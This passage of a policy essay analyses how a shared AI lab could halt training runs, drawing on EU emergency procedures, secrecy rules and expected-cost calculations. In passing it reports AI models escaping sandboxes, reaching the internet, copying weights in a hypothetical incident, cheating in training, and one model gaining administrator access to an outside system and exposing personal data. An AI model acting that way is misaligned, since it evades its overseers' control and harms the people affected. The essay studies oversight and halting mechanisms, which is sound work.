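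Fourteen days is 336 hours, enough for ministers to receive a report, consult their own experts and meet. An objection during that time would work like one against a draft EU law, because the model would not yet be in use for that research. Even the duty to discuss under the Ioannina mechanism could help, if the discussion ended before the waiting period did. But the wait begins only after training, so it would not have stopped the copying in the invented incident.

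Forethought has proposed a much broader pause in a note that it describes as work in progress. The United States would commit in advance to stop frontier AI development for one month, or about 730 hours, at the start of an "intelligence explosion". This is a period in which AI speeds up technological development so much that societies face many large changes within a few months or years. A panel of experts would decide when it had begun, guided by AI test results, investment figures and economic data.

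During that month, the United States would hold a convention to draft treaties on subjects such as further AI development, new weapons, resources in space and the rights of digital beings. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused their own frontier development and did not steal model weights or do anything similar. The author hopes the delegates would extend the convention if they needed more time, and expects the United States would probably still have the final say.

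This plan stops development before the governments negotiate, so it has the suspensive effect that the Ioannina mechanism lacks. The panel's finding starts the pause, and no government has to object. The weak point is any delay between the finding and the pause. If AI advanced very fast, it could transform the situation before the delegates met. Forethought replies that if countries settled the terms beforehand, the pause could begin as soon as the panel made its finding. It also considers an intelligence explosion lasting only days or weeks very unlikely.

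A month is also too long if the leading country is only a few weeks ahead of its rivals, and it gives those rivals another month to steal the weights. The author expects the lead to be longer but accepts that the plan might fail for this reason. A reader commenting below the note raises the opposite problem, that the panel might declare an intelligence explosion because AI had passed a test, even though progress was not exploding.

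The proposal does not specify what happens if the month ends without a treaty or an extension. Development would presumably restart, since the American commitment covers only that month. A government that disliked the draft treaties could then wait out the month and resume development.

### How the EU closes a bank overnight

The EU can act much faster than its lawmaking suggests. Regulation 806/2014 set up a procedure for "resolving" a large failing bank in the euro area, which means selling, restructuring or breaking it up without an ordinary bankruptcy. It has to be fast because depositors will try to withdraw their money once they hear that a bank is failing. The central body is the Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that prepares for bank failures. As the rules stood in 2017, Article 18 set out the following steps.

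1. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks, consults the Board and decides that a bank is failing or likely to fail. The Board may make this finding itself if it tells the ECB of its intention and the ECB does not make the finding within three calendar days.
2. The Board checks two more conditions. There must be no reasonable prospect that a private solution would prevent the failure in time, and resolution must be necessary in the public interest.
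3. If all the conditions hold, the Board adopts a resolution scheme, which determines what happens to the bank and whether to use money from a common fund. It sends the scheme to the Commission immediately, and a 24-hour period begins.
4. The Commission must endorse the scheme or object to its discretionary parts within those 24 hours. During the first 12, it may also ask the Council to object because resolution is not in the public interest, or to approve or reject a material change in the amount taken from the fund.
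5. The Council decides on such a request by simple majority. The scheme can take effect only if neither the Council nor the Commission objects within the 24 hours, and either body must give reasons for an objection.
6. If the Commission objects to the discretionary parts, or the Council approves a change to the amount, the Board has eight hours to revise the scheme. If the Council finds that resolution is not in the public interest, the bank goes through an orderly winding-up under national law.

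Even with a revision, at most 32 hours pass between sending the scheme and amending it. The equivalent period under Article 48, from the objection to the leaders' deadline, is about 90 times as long.

The Board first used its powers on Banco Popular, one of Spain's largest banks. On 6 June 2017 the ECB found that the bank was failing or likely to fail, because it had lost so much cash that it would soon be unable to pay its debts. The Board adopted a resolution scheme overnight, and the Commission endorsed it early on 7 June. Santander bought Popular for one euro. Popular's shareholders lost their investment, but its customers could use their accounts as usual that morning. The sequence took less than a day, and the Commission used only a small part of the 24 hours it is allowed.

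The preparation for the overnight sale had taken much longer. The ECB had supervised Popular since 2014, and the Board had adopted a resolution plan for it in December 2016. Popular had also spent weeks looking for a buyer, so potential bidders already knew something about its finances. A shared lab that copied only the 24-hour limit would lack most of what made the sale possible.

The EU's other well-known emergency power is slower. Article 122 TFEU lets the Council adopt economic measures on a proposal from the Commission, by qualified majority and without the Parliament's approval, particularly when there are severe difficulties in the supply of products such as energy. On 20 July 2022, the Commission proposed a plan to reduce gas consumption. Ministers reached a political agreement on 26 July, over Hungary's opposition, and adopted the regulation on 5 August. Sixteen days is very fast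 for a law that binds 27 countries. That might be fast enough to extend a halt in training, but it is too slow to start one during the invented incident, which was over in nine hours.

### What made the speed possible

The Board is a standing body, so on the night of 6 June nobody had to appoint experts or decide who was in charge. When a case concerns a single bank, the Board's permanent members meet with representatives of the national authorities concerned and try to reach consensus by a deadline the chair sets. If they fail, the permanent members decide by simple majority. Spain's authority could take part in the decision on Banco Popular and had to carry it out, but it could not delay the vote.

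A shared lab could have a similar body review a staff halt within a day. Its members would need to follow the run from the start, with access to the test results and monitoring records. Otherwise they would spend that day learning what the model was and how the lab had trained it.

The Board did not need to be certain of the facts to decide quickly. The accounting firm Deloitte, which valued Popular for the Board, estimated its worth at between €1.3 billion in the best case and minus €8.2 billion in the worst. The Board acted because depositors were leaving and the bank might not have been able to open in the morning. Evidence about a half-trained model could be at least as uncertain. But bank supervisors have seen many banks run out of cash, while no one has comparable experience with a model more capable than any before it.

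The prepared plan did not settle everything either. It had favoured bail-in, which keeps a bank going by making its investors and some of its creditors absorb the losses. That would not have replaced the missing cash quickly enough, so the Board chose a sale. The plan was still useful, partly because the Board had gathered information while writing it. A lab could likewise decide before each run who can stop it, which sites hold saved states, what work the chips can do during a halt and which tests must precede a restart. Staff would then have this information ready, even if they faced an unexpected danger.

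Of the two bodies that can object to a scheme, only the Council can consent by silence. Governments do not have to vote unless the Commission asks the Council to intervene. The Commission must endorse the scheme, and the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in 2024 that the scheme has no binding legal effect until it does. The Banco Popular sale therefore could not be approved by silence alone, because Commission officials had to read and endorse the scheme before the bank opened.

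For a lab, the important choice is what happens when governments don't vote. If a halt lapsed without a vote, a holiday or a failed video call could restart a dangerous run. If the halt instead lasted until enough governments objected, the same delay would only lose the lab another day of computing. Ministers could also then leave minor faults to the technical body and meet only when they wanted to overrule it.

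Bank resolution is fast partly because no single government can suspend a resolution scheme, refer it to the heads of government or demand more discussion. A government that wants to stop a scheme must persuade the Commission to propose this within 12 hours, then win a majority in the Council before the 24-hour deadline. A lab could protect its technical body in the same way during the first hours of a halt, then give governments the following weeks to review the halt.

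## Whether a halt needs secrecy

A shared AI lab might have to stop a training run without telling outsiders why, while the EU makes its laws under a treaty duty of openness. This difference doesn't count heavily against the EU devices as models, because EU governments do much of their bargaining in private. An emergency brake also moves a dispute from the most open stage of EU lawmaking to one of the most closed.

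### How public EU lawmaking is

Article 16(8) of the Treaty on European Union requires ministers to meet in public when they debate and vote on a draft law. Before ministers meet, a committee of national ambassadors and more than 150 groups of civil servants discuss the text in private and often largely determine its final form. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, described this system in a 2018 special report. El Harch writes in *Reasserting Transparency Standards in EU Legislative Procedures* that the Council's internal guidelines also exempt informal meetings of ministers.

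The Ombudsman found that the records of these meetings often attributed positions to unnamed "delegations". Officials also restricted working papers almost automatically, usually without needing to. While governments were still negotiating the EU's data protection law, the Council fully released 310 of its 321 restricted documents on request.

The Council has since become more open. The Council of the EU's *Council Annual Report on Access to Documents* (2026), a draft covering 2025, gives voting results for all 73 laws adopted that year. Of the 21,336 legislative documents the Council added to its public register, only 9% were public from the start, but 88% eventually became public. The public can therefore usually learn what governments said, though often too late to influence the negotiation.

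The European Council, which receives a draft law after a government pulls the brake, is much more closed. Its meetings are private and its members have a duty of secrecy under its rules of procedure (European Council, 2009). The minutes list documents, conclusions, decisions and formal statements, but not who argued for what. Under Article 48, the leaders can let a draft fall by doing nothing, so it could fail without a vote or a published explanation, although the European Council's president must report to the Parliament after each meeting.

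The Luxembourg compromise dates from an even more private period. The Council's 1958 rules, listed in CVCE's *Transparency*, closed all its meetings to the public unless ministers decided otherwise. As late as 1999, according to Hansard, the Council's secretariat kept no formal record of when states invoked the compromise.

This privacy would not be enough to protect a technical secret. Each member state may bring up to 20 people into the building where the leaders meet. The delegations of the Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief bring the total to as many as 565, not counting security and logistics staff. Most of them never enter the meeting room, but a lab would want far fewer people near the details of an unfixed security flaw.

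### How publicity discourages misuse

Fear of political damage is the main check on misuse of an emergency brake, and publicity strengthens that check. The Ombudsman argues that when governments' positions are published, governments take more responsibility for EU laws and are less likely to blame Brussels for decisions they helped to make. The same should apply to a brake, since a minister who stops a social security law has to defend the decision to colleagues who know the subject and to voters who might have gained from the law.

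In a closed meeting, colleagues still hear a government's reason, but voters cannot check whether it matches what the government says at home. *Integration without transparency*, a 2016 article on secrecy in the two councils, reports that the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, broke an election pledge during the Greek debt crisis by approving more emergency money for Greece. The leaders had few documents and decided by consensus, so outsiders could hardly tell whether any of them had defended their public positions in the room. Similarly, a member of a shared lab could cite safety to the board when it really wanted time for its own AI companies to catch up.

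Critics of an EU brake can read the draft law and judge whether it would harm a country's pension system. The evidence for halting AI training would be test results and monitoring records that only lab insiders had seen. Even if governments broadcast their whole debate, outsiders would struggle to judge it without that evidence.

Publicity can also make a dispute harder to settle, because a minister who has publicly called a training run dangerous will find it embarrassing to let the run resume. The Council makes a similar argument when it refuses to release documents, saying that outside pressure could make agreement less likely. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on how the European Parliament, the Council of the European Union*, issued in December 2024, found that the Council usually gave only generic reasons of this kind, without evidence of a specific risk. According to the 2016 article,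 there was no known systematic study of whether openness makes decisions slower or worse. The effect may be real, but it is a weak basis for keeping every dispute over a halt secret.

### What a lab would need to hide

A lab would have better reasons than the Council for keeping some information secret. If a model escaped its restrictions through a faulty network control, an attacker who learned of the fault could exploit it before engineers repaired it. The lab would need to keep the details secret until it had repaired the control at every site that used it. If OpenAI's September pause is a guide, the repair might take only a week or two.

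The location and condition of the model weights would have to stay secret for longer. During a halt, engineers may move saved states or decrypt them to examine them, which gives thieves new opportunities. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing weights. If the lab divided encrypted weights among its founders, as Forethought suggests, it would have to keep the location of each part secret for as long as the model was worth stealing.

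A halt could also reveal that the lab was losing its lead. Forethought wants the project to fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, so that it could slow down at crucial points. A rival that learned of a three-month halt might invest more in the hope of catching up.

Finally, the model might have shown a dangerous ability, such as designing a new pathogen. The lab could probably warn the public in general terms within weeks, but it might never be safe to publish the instructions the model produced. Other developers would learn even from a general warning that the ability was achievable.

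The table separates the reason for a halt from the fact that it has happened. The periods are estimated from how training works, not taken from published research.

| What the lab wants to protect | Must it hide the halt itself? | How long the need lasts |
|---|---|---|
| **An unrepaired weakness** | Perhaps for a few hours, while staff secure the systems | Until every affected site is repaired |
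| **The location and state of the weights** | Usually not | As long as the model is worth stealing |
| **The lab's lead** | Yes, if the news would encourage a rival | Until training resumes or the rival catches up |
| **A dangerous ability** | Usually not | Weeks for a general warning; possibly forever for the method |

The lab's only reason to hide a halt for months would be to protect its lead over competitors, and a halt that long would be difficult to hide. Thousands of chips would sit idle and the site's electricity use would fall, unless the lab used the chips for something else. Engineers, contractors and officials in several countries would also know about the halt. OpenAI and Anthropic both announced halts in 2026 while some of their work was still stopped, which suggests that a developer can disclose a halt without publishing all the technical details.

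Announcing a halt might also lead a rival government to slow its own programme, if it could verify that the shared lab had stopped. The lab could therefore announce each halt within a few days, with a broad reason, such as a security fault, and a date for the next review.

Under EU law on access to documents, an institution that refuses to release a document must identify a specific and foreseeable harm and consider releasing the harmless parts. *The Council must grant access to documents* (2023), from the Court of Justice of the EU, describes how the General Court, the EU's lower court, applied this test to internal working papers. In a 2025 case, the General Court let the Council withhold limited passages because releasing them could harm international relations or financial policy, but ruled that it had wrongly withheld the rest. The applicant has appealed. A lab could likewise require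 anyone who wants to keep part of a report secret to state what harm its release would cause and when that danger would end.

### What secrecy would hide from members

If a halt is secret, member governments may be unable to check that it is real. The company running the data centres could claim to have stopped a run while continuing it. A government with its own inspectors might notice, but one that relied on the company's reports would not. If the halt were public, outside researchers and the company's employees would have a better chance of exposing the deception.

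A refusal to halt is even easier to hide, because the chips keep running and there is no halt to announce. Suppose an engineer reports that a model has tried to copy itself, New Zealand asks for a halt, and the United States uses its majority to keep training. If the vote is secret, New Zealand's minister cannot tell parliament that the government objected, and the American government does not have to defend its decision to anyone outside the lab.

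Staff who disagreed with the refusal would need somewhere to take their concerns. Hastings-Woodhouse favours a channel that must resolve a dispute over one that only passes a complaint to managers. Her example is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a panel of three reviews an employee's objection. Its members preferably have relevant expertise and come from outside the employee's chain of command, and the employee can appeal against their decision.

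She also wants stronger protection for whistleblowers. US law protects government contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but an AI engineer may be unable to say how likely a danger is or when it will arise. She cites a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. In a shared lab, employees in Texas and Germany would work under different national laws, so the founding treaty would need to give them all the same protection.

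### How the nuclear agency reports in confidence

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, shows how members can oversee secret work without seeing all of it. It strictly protects the information from its inspections and bases its conclusions on its own staff's findings (IAEA, 2013). Its head, the Director General, reports those conclusions to the Board of Governors, which represents member states. The IAEA's *Drawing safeguards conclusions* says the Board receives one every year for each country with an inspection agreement in force. The public gets a separate annual statement, according to the American think tank FDD (2017).

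A shared lab could divide its information in the same way. A small technical group would see the exact weakness or method, every member government would learn what the group had concluded, and the public would learn that a halt had taken place. A yearly report would be far too slow for this, but the IAEA can also report quickly. On 13 June 2025, the day attacks on Iran's nuclear facilities began, its Director General reported to the Board and the UN Security Council, according to the IAEA (2026).

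Confidential reports sometimes become public. The IAEA's *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018* (2019) and *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) are both labelled "For official use only", yet both are available online, the first on a public blog. The agency may have approved the release of either report, or somebody may have leaked it. A lab should therefore assume that any report it sends to all its members could become public, and leave out details that would help an attacker.

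The IAEA's model also depends on its members trusting its staff. The agency inspects facilities that other organisations run, while a shared lab's staff would report on their own project. If those staff worked for an American company, a German or Japanese minister might reasonably want more than their conclusion.

### Representatives, records and delayed disclosure

Each founding member could appoint a representative with a security clearance to read the full evidence. The EU has a precedent in *Article 6 Confidentiality*, a rule for one of its specialised bodies. It applies the Council's security rules to the body's meetings, requires representatives to have adequate clearance, and keeps discussions secret unless all members agree to disclose them. Requiring unanimous agreement would suit a lab badly, because a government that had refused a justified halt could block disclosure of its refusal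 forever.

The five English-speaking founders in Forethought's proposal already have arrangements for sharing sensitive information. The Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea would need equivalent access, or they would vote on evidence that only the other five had read. Giving the whole board access would be riskier, because Forethought encourages China to join. If China invested enough to gain a seat, the Chinese government would learn about an unrepaired weakness in the lab from a full report to the board. The lab could give such details only to the founders' representatives and send the board a shorter report.

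The representatives should all receive an alert at the same time, so that no government can delay it or prepare its response before the others know. The US CRITIC system for urgent intelligence warnings worked this way in 1979. Any US official could write a warning, and an automated system sent it to every intended recipient at once, but only the National Security Agency could transmit the warnings. If one country's intelligence agency controlled the lab's alerts, it could hold back a warning its government did not want others to see, so the lab would need a channel run by several members.

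A sealed record would let people examine a decision later, even if only a few could see the evidence at the time. It should include every request for a halt, the evidence, each government's vote and its reasons. It must cover refusals as well as halts, because a refusal may leave no other trace. Each founder could keep an encrypted copy, so that no single government could alter or destroy the record unnoticed.

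An independent inspector could read the record before it became public. In January 2026, the Council let the Ombudsman inspect a classified document on its premises, with its officials present, after a lawyer complained that it had refused to release the document. The inspection took place about three months after the Ombudsman opened the inquiry. That would be too slow during a dangerous training run, so the lab's inspector would need permanent access and a security clearance in advance.

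The lab could also publish numbers before it published documents. The Council reports how many classified documents it leaves out of its public register (1,008 in 2025). The lab could report each quarter how many requests for a halt it had received and how many it had refused. If staff had made 12 requests and the board had refused them all, parliaments would know to ask questions, even without the technical details.

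A fixed date for releasing the record would give governments a reason to behave well while the record was still sealed. The Council already releases some documents after a delay. It withheld certain papers during negotiations over EU migration laws, which it and the Parliament adopted in May 2024, and published them that September, according to Lexploria's copy of a later court judgment. But that delay depended on when the negotiations ended. If a lab could wait for a training run or a repair to end before disclosing, it could postpone disclosure indefinitely.

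The lab could instead release the votes and general reasons after 90 days, and the technical record after two years, unless a supermajority agreed to withhold a passage for a further fixed period. These periods are only examples, and a method for making a weapon might have to stay secret permanently. Disclosure would also come too late to stop a dangerous run, so the cleared representatives would still need the power to demand a halt while the evidence was secret.

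## Whether a mistaken halt can be undone

A shared AI lab could stop a training run that was safe, or continue one that was dangerous. EU governments can make similar mistakes by blocking a good law or adopting a bad one, but they can usually correct either mistake later. A lab could resume a run it had stopped unnecessarily, but it might not be able to correct the mistake of continuing a dangerous one.

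### The two mistakes compared

When a government wrongly blocks an EU law, the Commission can try again with a different text. Britain blocked a law on artists' resale rights in 1999, and it passed two years later as Directive 2001/84/EC, after countries without such a right won extra years before they had to apply it to the heirs of dead artists. But a worker who has paid into pension systems in two countries may retire during the delay on less than the blocked law would have given her, and a later law may not make up the difference.

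The EU can amend or repeal a bad law, but this is slow because it normally has to go through the whole legislative procedure again. Thirteen states could therefore keep the law in force against the wishes of the other 14. By the time a change passes, national parliaments may have rewritten their own laws and companies may have spent heavily on complying.

A lab can resume a stopped run from its saved state, and may learn something while the run is idle. During its September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Tribune quotes the company as saying that some agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws the agents had used, then resumed training. The Straits Times reports that the exercise also exposed a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites rely on. A halt after a false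 alarm could be just as useful if staff ran similar tests.

The results of wrongly continuing vary much more. Anthropic could undo its model's cheating in February by rolling back three days. Other damage can be only partly repaired. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, a report on the company's stock market filing, describes four models that got out of their test environments and used real computer systems in sessions of 10 to 34 hours. An early version of one model gained administrator access to an outside organisation's system, changed its settings and opened an individual's personal data. The organisation can restore its settings and change its passwords, but it cannot make the data private again.

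Some mistakes cannot be undone. In July 2025 Sam Altman postponed the release of an OpenAI model that anyone could download, because the company could not recall the weights once they were out. Liberal.gr's *Techcrunch* reports that he wanted more safety tests first and did not know how long they would take. Stolen weights are equally hard to recover, and the lab may not know who has them. Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive most AI disasters, including wars and engineered diseases, but not an AI system able to disempower people permanently. Other experts consider that outcome less likely, but nobody has proposed a way to reverse it.

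A lab should therefore need less evidence and fewer people's agreement to halt a run than to deploy a model. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a similar division for her board's votes. A simple majority could approve a new testing method, which the board can easily drop, while internal deployment would need a supermajority.

### When a halt is worth its cost

Under a simple rule, the lab should halt when p × H > L, where p is the probability of serious harm, H is the size of that harm and L is the loss from stopping.

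The numbers in this example are invented. A monitor reports that a model may be trying to copy its weights. Staff estimate a 1% chance that continuing would lead to serious harm, which they put at $1 trillion. A seven-day halt would cost $5 billion and remove the danger. The expected harm from continuing is 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion. That is more than the halt would cost, so the lab should halt, even though 99 out of 100 such alarms would be false.

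The break-even probability is $5 billion divided by $1 trillion, or 0.5%, so a slight suspicion is enough to justify stopping training. If delaying the finished model by a week also cost $5 billion, and deploying it could do the same harm, the lab should deploy only if it was more than 99.5% sure that the model was safe.

Staff should repeat the calculation as they learn more. Suppose that after three days, tests reduce the chance of harm to 0.1%. The expected harm is now $1 billion, and the four remaining days would cost nearly $2.9 billion, so the lab should resume early.

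Nobody has reliable values for p and H. A minister who thinks human extinction is possible could set H so high that training could never resume under the rule. Scher and colleagues come close to this position. They call a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable and point out that governments strictly limit other dangers that are hundreds of times less likely.

H should include only the harm the halt would prevent. If a less careful developer would build the same dangerous model six months later, halting the shared lab's run might only postpone the harm. Scher and colleagues accept this, which is why they want a halt to cover every country. For a lab with outside rivals, C also has to include any danger from letting those rivals take the lead.

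### Costs that a restart does not recover

Idle hardware is the easiest cost to estimate. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026), Anthropic expects to pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month, or roughly $100 million a day, for computing capacity once it has all been delivered. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* puts the company's total commitments for chips and servers since late 2025 at no less than $417 billion. Anthropic owes that money whatever happens to its business, and a halt does not reduce either bill.

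A developer can reduce the loss by moving people and machines to other tasks. During its six-week delay, Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 others were to follow, according to UA.News. Amodei said that smaller research projects would make up some of the lost time, but by no means all of it.

Better monitoring could prevent some halts, but it uses computing power. Profile.ru's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности* reports OpenAI's estimate that its expanded monitoring needs about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. At that rate, monitoring a 100-day run would use as much computing power as would be lost by leaving the run's chips idle for 20 days.

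A lost lead is harder to make up. Amodei said that only a few months usually separate the American developers, and that their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to 12 months, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If rivals kept a steady pace, a six-week halt would use up about 23% of a six-month lead, or 12% of a 12-month lead.

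Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post critical of Anthropic, quotes Amodei as saying that the company held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months. That was a delay in release, so a halt in training might sacrifice more or less of a lead. Delay also costs revenue, because more than 80% of Anthropic's sales in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak.

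The rise in Anthropic's share price on the day Amodei announced the November delay is poor evidence that the delay cost the company little. The shares closed 15.9% higher, but Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy them that day.

If a rival overtook the lab during a mistaken halt, restarting the run might not restore the lab's position. Amodei opposes a general pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks that the American lead over China is larger than Amodei suggests and that there are other ways to manage the risk. The larger the lead, the more often the lab could halt by mistake without being overtaken. Forethought proposes larger training runs to give labs this freedom to stop, and accepts that they would bring AGI sooner.

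During a halt, engineers who joined to build the most capable models might also leave for a company still training them. The lab might then lack the people who knew how to restart its run. No developer appears to have published figures on this. Continuing to train can also drive staff away, as when the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Amodei says many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice, so a well-run halt might help with hiring.

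Finally, a temporary halt could last because too few members agree to end it. If resuming took a supermajority of six of the nine members, any four could keep the run stopped. If an alarm were false and each member, judging independently, had a 70% chance of recognising this, the lab would get six votes 73% of the time. It would get the five votes needed for a simple majority 90% of the time.

A company that pauses its own training can restart too easily. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough, and that no outsider can check when the delayed run was due to begin. In the shared lab, other members could insist on better evidence before a restart, but they could also prolong an unjustified halt.

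### How many governments should it take?

Letting more governments halt training makes the lab less likely to miss a danger but more likely to stop unnecessarily. Suppose each of nine members wrongly calls for a halt in 2% of months and notices a real danger 60% of the time. These rates are also invented, and the calculation assumes the members make their mistakes independently.

If one member can stop the run, the lab avoids a false halt only when all nine judge correctly. The probability of that is 0.98⁹, or about 83%, so a false halt occurs in about 17% of months. The lab misses a real danger only if all nine members miss it, which has a probability of 0.4⁹, or about 0.03%. The table gives results for larger numbers of members.

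| Members needed to halt | False halt in a given month | At least one false halt in a year | Real danger missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One** | 17% | 89% | 0.03% |
| **Two** | 1.3% | 15% | 0.4% |
| **Three** | 0.06% | 0.7% | 2.5% |
| **Five** | Almost never | Almost never | 27% |

Requiring a second member to agree to a halt prevents more than 90% of false halts, and the lab still catches 99.6% of real dangers. Requiring a majority prevents almost all false halts, but the lab misses more than a quarter of real dangers.

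The expected-cost rule can help decide whether a halt should require one member or two. Suppose a real danger arises in 1% of months, a missed danger costs $1 trillion, and a false halt costs $5 billion. Requiring two members would save about $760 million a month in false halts and add about $35 million a month in expected harm. Requiring one would be better only if a missed danger cost more than about $21 trillion. People who fear losing control of AI altogether would put the harm at least that high.

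The calculation also leaves out the time it takes to find a second government. In the hypothetical incident where a model copied its own weights, a delay of a few hours would have mattered more than the difference between these miss rates.

### Why the members' mistakes would not be independent

The nine governments would probably make many of the same mistakes, because they would rely on the same monitoring records from the same contractor. Suppose the monitors fail to record one danger in ten, and each member notices two-thirds of the recorded dangers. Each member still notices 60% of all dangers, but the lab now misses about 10% whether it requires one member or two for a halt. Adding a tenth government would hardly help, but a second monitoring system built by different people might help a great deal.

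False alarms could also coincide. If one faulty test alarmed all nine governments at once in 2% of months, the lab would be falsely halted in 2% of months whether a halt required one signature or two, because the second government would be relying on the same faulty result.

Politics would also connect the founders' decisions. The five English-speaking founders share intelligence, so an error in one country's assessment could spread to the others. All eight smaller founders might hesitate if the United States made clear that it wanted to continue. Each might also leave the unpopular decision to another, so that no one acted on a danger several had noticed. Belgium's restraint in the EU suggests that a government may see valid grounds for using a brake and still not use it, so a 60% detection rate may overstate how often governments would actually call a halt.

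If governments used halts as leverage, the false-alarm rate would be higher than 2%, and those halts would come when a delay would hurt the lab most. The figures in the table are therefore better for comparing rules than for predicting how often a real lab would stop.

### Ways to end a mistaken halt

Automatic expiry would end a halt on a fixed date unless members renewed it. A 14-day limit would cap the cost of a false halt at $10 billion in the earlier example, and it would leave an obstructive government with less to bargain over. But a real danger might last longer than the halt. OpenAI's September pause would have fitted within 14 days, but some of Anthropic's riskier training tasks stayed paused for weeks. If members could not agree to renew the halt, the run would restart with the fault still there. The lab could reduce this risk by resuming training on the expiry date only if staff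 had finished a set list of tests.

Like automatic expiry, the EU's four-month limit settles the matter on a set date if nobody acts. But under Article 48, the draft law ends on that date, so the objector gets what it wanted. If a lab copied this limit and its members stayed deadlocked, it would abandon the run, whereas an expiring halt would let the run continue. Even then, if the lab kept the saved state, members could later approve a new run that started from it, much as the Commission can propose a blocked law again.

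**Renewal by a rising majority** would require more support the longer a halt lasted. One government might be able to stop a training run for three days, two governments for two weeks, and five for any longer. In the earlier example, this would cut the cost of a mistaken halt by a single government from $5 billion to about $2.1 billion, without slowing the first response. Hastings-Woodhouse's protocol requires more senior approval for longer halts, rather than more votes.

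This schedule works only if the evidence improves while the run is stopped. If each member still had only a 60% chance of recognising a real danger after two weeks, the five-vote requirement would end 27% of justified halts. If tests had raised that chance to 90%, it would end fewer than one in a thousand. The lab would therefore have to give every member the new test results before each vote. A halt with five supporters could continue indefinitely, so members would also need to renew it regularly.

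None of the EU devices requires more support to prolong a halt as time passes. The Ioannina mechanism needs the same support however long the discussion lasts, and one government can use the Article 48 brake to suspend the procedure for the full four months. A fixed supermajority for resuming a training run also stays the same over time, so the same four members could keep the run stopped on the first day and a year later. Forethought wants its project to avoid locking in major decisions where possible, and requiring more support for each renewal would suit that aim better.

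**A limit on repeated use** might allow each government one halt a year on its own authority and require a co-signer for any others. This would stop a government from calling a new halt each time the last one expired. But it could also lead a government to save its only halt for a greater danger and ignore one that seemed minor but later turned out to be serious.

At the invented false-alarm rate, each member would have about a 21% chance of wasting its halt within 12 months, so about two of the nine would have none left by then. If the other seven still judged independently, the chance that they would all miss a real danger would be about 0.16%, compared with 0.03% for all nine. That increase is small, but a government with no halt left might be the only one with inspectors at the right data centre. The co-signing rule would still let it act if it could persuade one other member.

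## Who decides whether a halt was justified

A shared AI lab can penalise mistaken halts, or limit how often a member calls them, only if somebody has the authority to decide which halts were mistaken. The EU mostly avoids this question by letting a government that uses one of its brakes declare for itself that it has good grounds. Other governments and the courts have only limited ways to challenge that declaration.

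### Grounds that governments declare for themselves

Article 82(3) requires only that a government "considers" fundamental aspects of its criminal justice system to be affected, and the Luxembourg compromise does not say what counts as a very important interest. In May 1982 a British MP suggested a definition that would separate essential interests from convenient ones. Peter Walker, the agriculture minister, replied that it would be difficult to find words to cover every case. Until then, he said, the Community had accepted each government's own view of its interests (Hansard (1982)).

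This deference is sensible because a government usually knows its own legal system, and what its voters will tolerate, better than its partners do. But it also lets the government exaggerate these constraints.

A court could review such a claim in theory. Öberg explains that the Commission or another member state would have to sue the government for breaching the treaties, arguing that it had used the brake illegally and failed in its duty of sincere cooperation. The word "considers" would make the case hard to win. In his view, the Court of Justice could decide what kinds of national rule may count as fundamental, but would exceed its powers if it assessed the content of one country's fundamental rules. He therefore thinks the Court should intervene only against a "manifestly" illegitimate use of the brake, when someone has shown that the government acted mainly for political reasons.

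Öberg takes this test from cases on the misuse of powers. In a judgment reproduced by CVCE, the Court required "objective, relevant and consistent" signs that an authority's main purpose differed from its stated one. A minister who stopped a criminal law to win a concession on fishing would probably not leave such signs in writing. The case would probably also come too late, because infringement proceedings usually take much longer than the four months that a brake suspends a draft.

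### The farm price vote of May 1982

Governments can judge each other's claims faster than a court can, and they did so in Britain's 1982 dispute over farm prices. Agriculture ministers from the European Economic Community's ten members had been negotiating that year's guaranteed prices since January, and at their meeting on 10 and 11 May every government except Britain withdrew its remaining objections, according to Walker's statement in Hansard (1982).

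Walker wanted changes to a few products, but his main objection was to the Community's budget. Britain paid in much more than it received, and farming took about two-thirds of the spending. The new prices would add about £120 million a year to the British contribution. He refused to approve them until the governments had agreed on a refund. Hansard's *European Community* records that when the chair tried to take a majority vote at that meeting, Walker said very important national interests were at stake, and the ministers took no decision.

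A week later the same plea failed. Foreign ministers discussed a refund on 17 May without reaching agreement, and the Belgian minister in the chair went ahead with a vote on 18 May. That day Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister, sent President François Mitterrand of France a message saying she did not believe he intended to destroy the Luxembourg compromise by allowing the vote, according to the Margaret Thatcher Foundation. France voted anyway, and seven governments approved the 62-clause package while Britain, Denmark and Greece refused to take part (Hansard (1982)).

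A minister later told Parliament that some of the seven had argued that a government could invoke the compromise only over the subject directly under discussion (Hansard). France said that Britain had misused its veto. Even the governing party's briefing note, *The European Community* (Conservative Research Department, 1982), accepted that Britain had no objection to the main substance of the price agreement.

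Lord Soames, a former agriculture minister and European commissioner, had similar doubts. He told the House of Lords that a veto would have been proper if Britain had wanted no price rise at all. But Britain had already accepted most of the increase, and he thought it was delaying the increase to get what it wanted on the budget.

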